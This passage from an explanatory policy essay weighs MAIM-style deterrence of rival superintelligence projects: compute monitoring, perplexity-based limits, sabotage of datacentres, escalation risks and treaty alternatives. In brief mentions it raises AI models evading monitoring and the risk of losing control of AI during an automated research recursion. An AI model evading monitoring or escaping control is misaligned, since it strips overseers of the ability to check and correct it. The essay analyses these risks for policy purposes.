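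Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the working buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. An intelligence agency could presumably narrow the range, but the images do not show what the chips are doing. The campus probably serves many kinds of customer, and Huawei designed its servers both for training large models and for running them. A cloud service and a bid for superintelligence could therefore look the same from above, which is very close to Arnold's false alarm.

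It has also become more plausible that a state would miss a rival's breakthrough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

If an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. A developer willing to wait six months could complete the same run with about 16,000 H100s, a fifth of the number at Horinger. A government that looked only for the largest datacentres could overlook a project of that size.

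backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the figures really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that even with recent gains in efficiency a developer would need about that many to match the first version of Claude Fable 5. He had also guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, and after Kaplan's disclosure he halved the guess.

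A recursion takes far more than one training run, because the developer must also run thousands of AI researchers and give them computers for their experiments. Kaplan himself still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures therefore undermine a limit on training runs more than they undermine the red line that Hendrycks proposes. They would undermine the red line too if the same gains in efficiency greatly reduced the computing power needed to run the AI researchers.

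The companies' own disclosures also came late. According to the trend Cotra and Denain fitted, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the data until November. Anthropic's data included three unreleased models from August, September and November, as 机器之心 reported to Chinese readers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above anything Anthropic had released. Foreign agencies may have known all this already. If they did not, a recursion of the length Hendrycks and Khoja expect could have been well under way before anyone abroad heard of it.

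### Perplexity as an agreed limit

OpenAI's publication came with a proposal that might give states a clearer line. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, and other measurements. Companies would promise not to pass a limit until they reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test.

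He proposed this as a standard for companies and did not connect it to sabotage. Still, a number like this would avoid some of the problems with using a recursion as the red line. It is easy to communicate, and it applies whether people or AIs did the research, so a company could not stay below it by keeping a few humans involved.

However, the number might not track the danger. Kaplan objects that companies could easily game it and would be pushed towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that period.

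Comparing companies is also difficult. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and perplexity usually measures how well a model predicts each token. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic would seem closer to a limit than OpenAI even if their models were equally good. Measuring per character would fix this. The companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, because a model that has seen the text will predict it too well.

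According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic would rather combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the development work AI performs. Independent evaluators with access to the labs would take part. This would cover more of the danger but require more judgement. When METR assessed AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic had invited METR in, whereas inspectors from a hostile government would probably see less and have less trust in what they saw. Even a state that won the right to inspect might therefore not be sure whether its rival had crossed the line.

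### Stopping a project or delaying it

A state that decides to act must be able to do enough damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it can, because nobody can protect a large above-ground datacentre from missiles, and building underground is slow and expensive. Abecassis replies that sabotage would only delay the project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training ended and could return to an earlier saved version, even if they never learned who had interfered.

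Attacks on hardware are more destructive, but Abecassis doubts they would reach enough of it. Even the Stuxnet worm, he writes, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips may differ in design and sit in many buildings under different owners, and an operator who noticed a worm could limit the damage by switching off the power. If a worm destroyed 11 percent of the chips at Horinger, the 36-day training run would take about 40 days. A competent attacker might do better by attacking the power supply or cooling, which all the chips in a building depend on.

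Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in any game. He admits the sample is limited. The games also reflect only what the players and organisers thought would happen, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

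In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit several datacentres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

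Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline in September, at least six months after the attack. AWS had effectively lost its Bahrain region and could not recover the data in one of its three zones in the Emirates. This supports the claim that large datacentres are vulnerable, and the attack used drones rather than hypersonic missiles. But most customers were disrupted for less time because they resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, as Haranas also reports.

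An AI developer would find it harder to move to another datacentre than many cloud customers would. Those customers need only a small part of a datacentre, while a frontier project needs tens of thousands of chips that work together, and spare capacity is scarce. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could slow any rebuilding by blocking the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the developer could keep copies of its model and code elsewhere, so it would lose time and equipment but little of what it had learned. A company with several large sites might lose only part of its capacity.

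The strikes may also make future sabotage harder. The Emirates are considering underground datacentres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat such fortification as a warning sign, but a country whose datacentres were just hit by drones has an ordinary reason to build underground. Its rivals would have to work out whether it was doing so because of Iran or because of them.

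A delay of six months can still matter a lot. If a leader that is six months ahead loses its datacentres on the day it starts a recursion, a follower working at the old speed will have caught up by the time the leader recovers six months later. But if the leader then restarts the recursion from its saved models at ten times the old speed, it will be nine months ahead after one month. The follower would have to attack again within weeks, start its own recursion, or have used the six months to get an agreement.

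## Whether the threat would prevent a war or start one

A state that has to attack a rival's AI project every few weeks is close to being at war with that rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this danger in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal. The three are researchers at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. They argued that the threat of sabotage was not credible and would not stop a determined state anyway. Worse, they thought the threat could start a war by mistake.

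### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in February 2026 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds, because much of the AI work happens at a few very large sites. But even one missile could be dangerous. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China apparently has no way to launch a conventional long-range missile strike that Washington would recognise as conventional. American commanders might have to choose a response before they knew whether the warhead was nuclear.

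A state can also deter attacks on its AI projects, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja treat such American threats as evidence that a vague red line can deter. If they are right, the same threats should discourage China from crippling an American AI project by cyberattack, so one of their best examples of deterrence also counts against MAIM.

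Threats of espionage and small acts of sabotage are much more credible than threats of larger attacks, because states already do both to each other without going to war. But these measures probably also delay a project the least, which is a problem for MAIM.

### Whether the threat would change a builder's mind

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state ends up in essentially the same position whether it gives up an AI project or loses it to sabotage. If so, the state may as well try. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 1,000 and has to spend 100 on the attempt. Even with an 80 percent chance that sabotage succeeds, the attempt is worth 200 on average, twice what the government spends. Giving up would be the better choice only if sabotage succeeded more than nine times in ten.

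The two losses are unequal, though. MAIM is mainly meant to deter an intelligence recursion. A company that gives up a recursion keeps its datacentres, existing models and customers, all of which it may lose if a rival bombs the datacentres. The objection is therefore strongest against the threat of quiet interference with a training run, where the owner loses little more than the run. Bombing would do much more damage, but it is also the least credible threat.

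Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder, which they expect to slow even a determined state. That is a reasonable defence, but it changes the policy from deterring a project to attacking it repeatedly, and every attack could escalate. If each attack carried a 5 percent chance of war, ten attacks would carry about a 40 percent chance.

### War by mistake

Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia, because nobody would know exactly when a rival's project had become dangerous. They call the result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

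The nuclear comparison makes MAIM look slightly worse than it is. An attack on exposed bombers can disarm the victim, but a country that loses a datacentre still has missiles and hackers it can use to wreck the attacker's datacentres. This reassurance fails near the end of a race if one side expects its AI to be able to block any later attack. The other side would then have its strongest reason to strike, while still unsure how close its rival was to superintelligence.

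According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these dangers come from the race itself. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack too early with or without MAIM. Russia, with its weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. They expect norms to adapt, as norms did to mutual assured destruction, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930.

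The first reply is largely right. MAIM should be compared with a race that has no agreed rules, which could also end in a mistaken attack. But MAIM adds a risk of its own, because "Superintelligence Strategy" advises states to leave their projects open to attack. The claim of self-defence is weaker, because it depends on the attacker having judged the project correctly. An American company that thought it was building a better programming model would regard a Chinese attack as aggression, and Congress would probably agree.

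Both sides may also overestimate the chance of an attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low. They think a state would be relatively more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one, so the country in the lead may be the more likely attacker. Their finding suggests that threats at the top of the escalation ladder are mostly bluffs, but it offers little evidence about covert sabotage because it concerns war.

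### A 25 percent estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The estimate has three steps:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power (70 percent).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
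3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes the six-month delay, so the chance that an attack causes that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The third step is whether the United States then backs down. It does in 25 percent of cases and does not in the other 17 percent, which could mean war or a race that continues under attack.

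The result is sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows (all figures are percentages).

| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | Attack causes delay | Delay, and US backs down | Delay, and US does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 60, 60 (Delaney) | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| 60, 50, 50 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 80, 70, 70 | 56 | 39 | 17 |
| 30, 60, 60 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 70, 60, 30 | 42 | 13 | 29 |

Moving every input by ten points in either direction lowers the 25 percent to 15 or raises it to 39. The last row is the most worrying for supporters of MAIM because if China is likely to attack and the United States is unlikely to back down, the policy mostly produces confrontations.

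The estimate also leaves out the case in which MAIM works best, where the United States never races because it expects an attack. No attack takes place in that case, so the estimate's second step is not met. The 25 percent therefore measures how often sabotage would work after deterrence had failed.

China might also attack simply to keep up, even if it did not fear disempowerment. A commenter under Delaney's post makes this point and gives higher probabilities of 90 percent for Chinese alarm, 95 percent for low-level sabotage and 70 percent for American restraint, or about 60 percent overall. However, the 95 percent is the chance that China tries sabotage, and the attempt might not delay the Americans by six months. The commenter puts the chance of direct strikes at only 20 percent, which lowers the overall figure to 13 percent.

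### What China fears

The first step needs evidence about Chinese thinking, and the available evidence is mixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. China would therefore be unlikely to be reassured that a private company was building superintelligence.

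Still, China may not expect to lose everything. In February 2026 Mazarr wrote that, by most accounts, Chinese experts saw no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They saw the competition as gradual, and cared as much about spreading AI through the economy as about having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Another commenter doubts that elderly party leaders would take the danger seriously without a demonstration, especially when their own technology companies kept telling them China was only slightly behind.

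These accounts suggest that 70 percent was too high for early 2026, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would think during a recursion. Mazarr was writing before OpenAI and Anthropic published the data that pointed to faster progress. A Chinese government that feared an uncontrolled AI would also have a reason to act, even if it trusted American intentions completely. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), a Chinese commentary on American strategy debates from Fudan University, describes models that keep resetting expectations and asks what last strategic card *humanity* should hold in reserve.

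### Pledges and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If so, no single advance would give one country absolute power, and neither would have much reason to strike. He expects smaller, more frequent dangers, such as terrorists with a new pathogen or an AI that damages the power grid.

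He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Besides the pledges, it consists of good intelligence on Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. The United States would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare power grids, computer networks and the public for attacks and accidents. Much of this would be worth doing even if China never planned an attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that countries able to absorb the harm from AI accidents and misuse will gain an advantage over those that can't.

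The plan depends on progress being gradual, and Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change the situation. A tenfold recursion would be such a threshold. The pledges would then be hardest to keep, because China's promise not to attack depends on its confidence in what the Americans would do with their lead.

Patell and Guest have a simple model of this problem. Suppose China would lose c by attacking now and V if the United States came to dominate it later. If p is the chance that the United States turns aggressive once it has the power, China will hold back only if pV is no greater than c. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, an American promise of restraint has to be at least 90 percent reliable, even though presidents change and the temptation to break the promise grows with American power. The promise can be less reliable if China is unsure that the United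 States will gain such power at all. If China sees only a one in four chance of the United States gaining it, China can tolerate a 40 percent chance of aggression instead of 10 percent.

One of their more speculative ideas would discourage the United States from breaking its promise. Washington could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. This would be a negotiated version of the vulnerability that MAIM relies on.

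A second RAND proposal depends less on the pace of progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster on the way to human-level AI, whatever course it takes, and keep as many options open as possible. Unlike MAIM, the strategy does not try to slow anyone down. A country that can survive its rival's successes has less reason to attack early. But the race continues, along with any risk of losing control of AI, and a country that fell years behind in a recursion might not be able to build its countermeasures in time.

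### A treaty with earlier limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping AI development well before a recursion. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

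The numbers are fairly consistent. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. But a big site like Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could pass the upper limit in less than nine hours, so inspectors would have to watch it constantly.

Such limits are much clearer than a red line at full automation, and they apply whether the danger is American dominance or an uncontrolled AI. The treaty still ultimately relies on force. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator, but would let governments escalate to other ways of disrupting its project.

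Better algorithms are the main technical threat to the plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run below the lower limit could produce a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁴ operations. They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and that governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

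This is a lot to ask of two governments that distrust each other, for a halt that might last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures. Hendrycks and Khoja would establish deterrence first because of the same distrust.

### Racing behind defences

Wildeford and Delaney describe, but don't recommend, a strategy in which the United States refuses to accept MAIM. It would harden its datacentres, conceal how far its AI had advanced and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked. This would keep a decisive American victory possible, and they don't think it is obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks agreed red lines.

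The threat of massive retaliation also has a credibility problem. A president might well respond to a missile strike on Tennessee, but would be very unlikely to start a war over a training run that had failed for reasons nobody could prove. Concealment would also encourage China to assume the worst. If the project succeeded, the strategy would not help control the AI.

Hardening datacentres would take time that a racing country may not have. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which favours a national project, says that moving the supply chains for datacentre components to the United States would take years. That delay would give China time to attack first. Building with the parts available now could put Chinese sabotage tools inside the most sensitive sites.

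### Whether to protect datacentres

These strategies conflict most sharply in practice over how well to protect datacentres. Delaney says that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should follow the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* on remote sites and limited computer security, while those who prefer the race should harden the sites and learn to spread training across many of them. Mazarr's advice on datacentres is close to what Delaney recommends for the race, although Mazarr's aim is to prevent an attack rather than to win.

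Even supporters of MAIM want to keep chips from terrorists. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the paper, notes that the United States benefits when Russia knows where Russian nuclear material is, and applies the same reasoning to advanced chips.

Policy advocates in Washington are moving towards stronger protection for reasons unrelated to winning a race to superintelligence. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls keeping datacentres running a national security priority, because government and the armed forces increasingly depend on them. ARI (2026) wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, partly because a flaw in one company's model can spread to everything other industries have built on it. Following their advice could also make American AI projects harder to sabotage.

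It would also raise the stakes of an attack, since a strike on a datacentre that runs hospitals and military logistics would disrupt those services as well as the AI project. One option would be to protect the datacentres that provide services and leave those that develop frontier AI exposed. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the two countries could agree on more specialised infrastructure. At present, though, the same chips can often do both jobs, and a company that lost its exposed site could move its research to a protected one. The division would work only if inspectors could check what the protected chips were doing.
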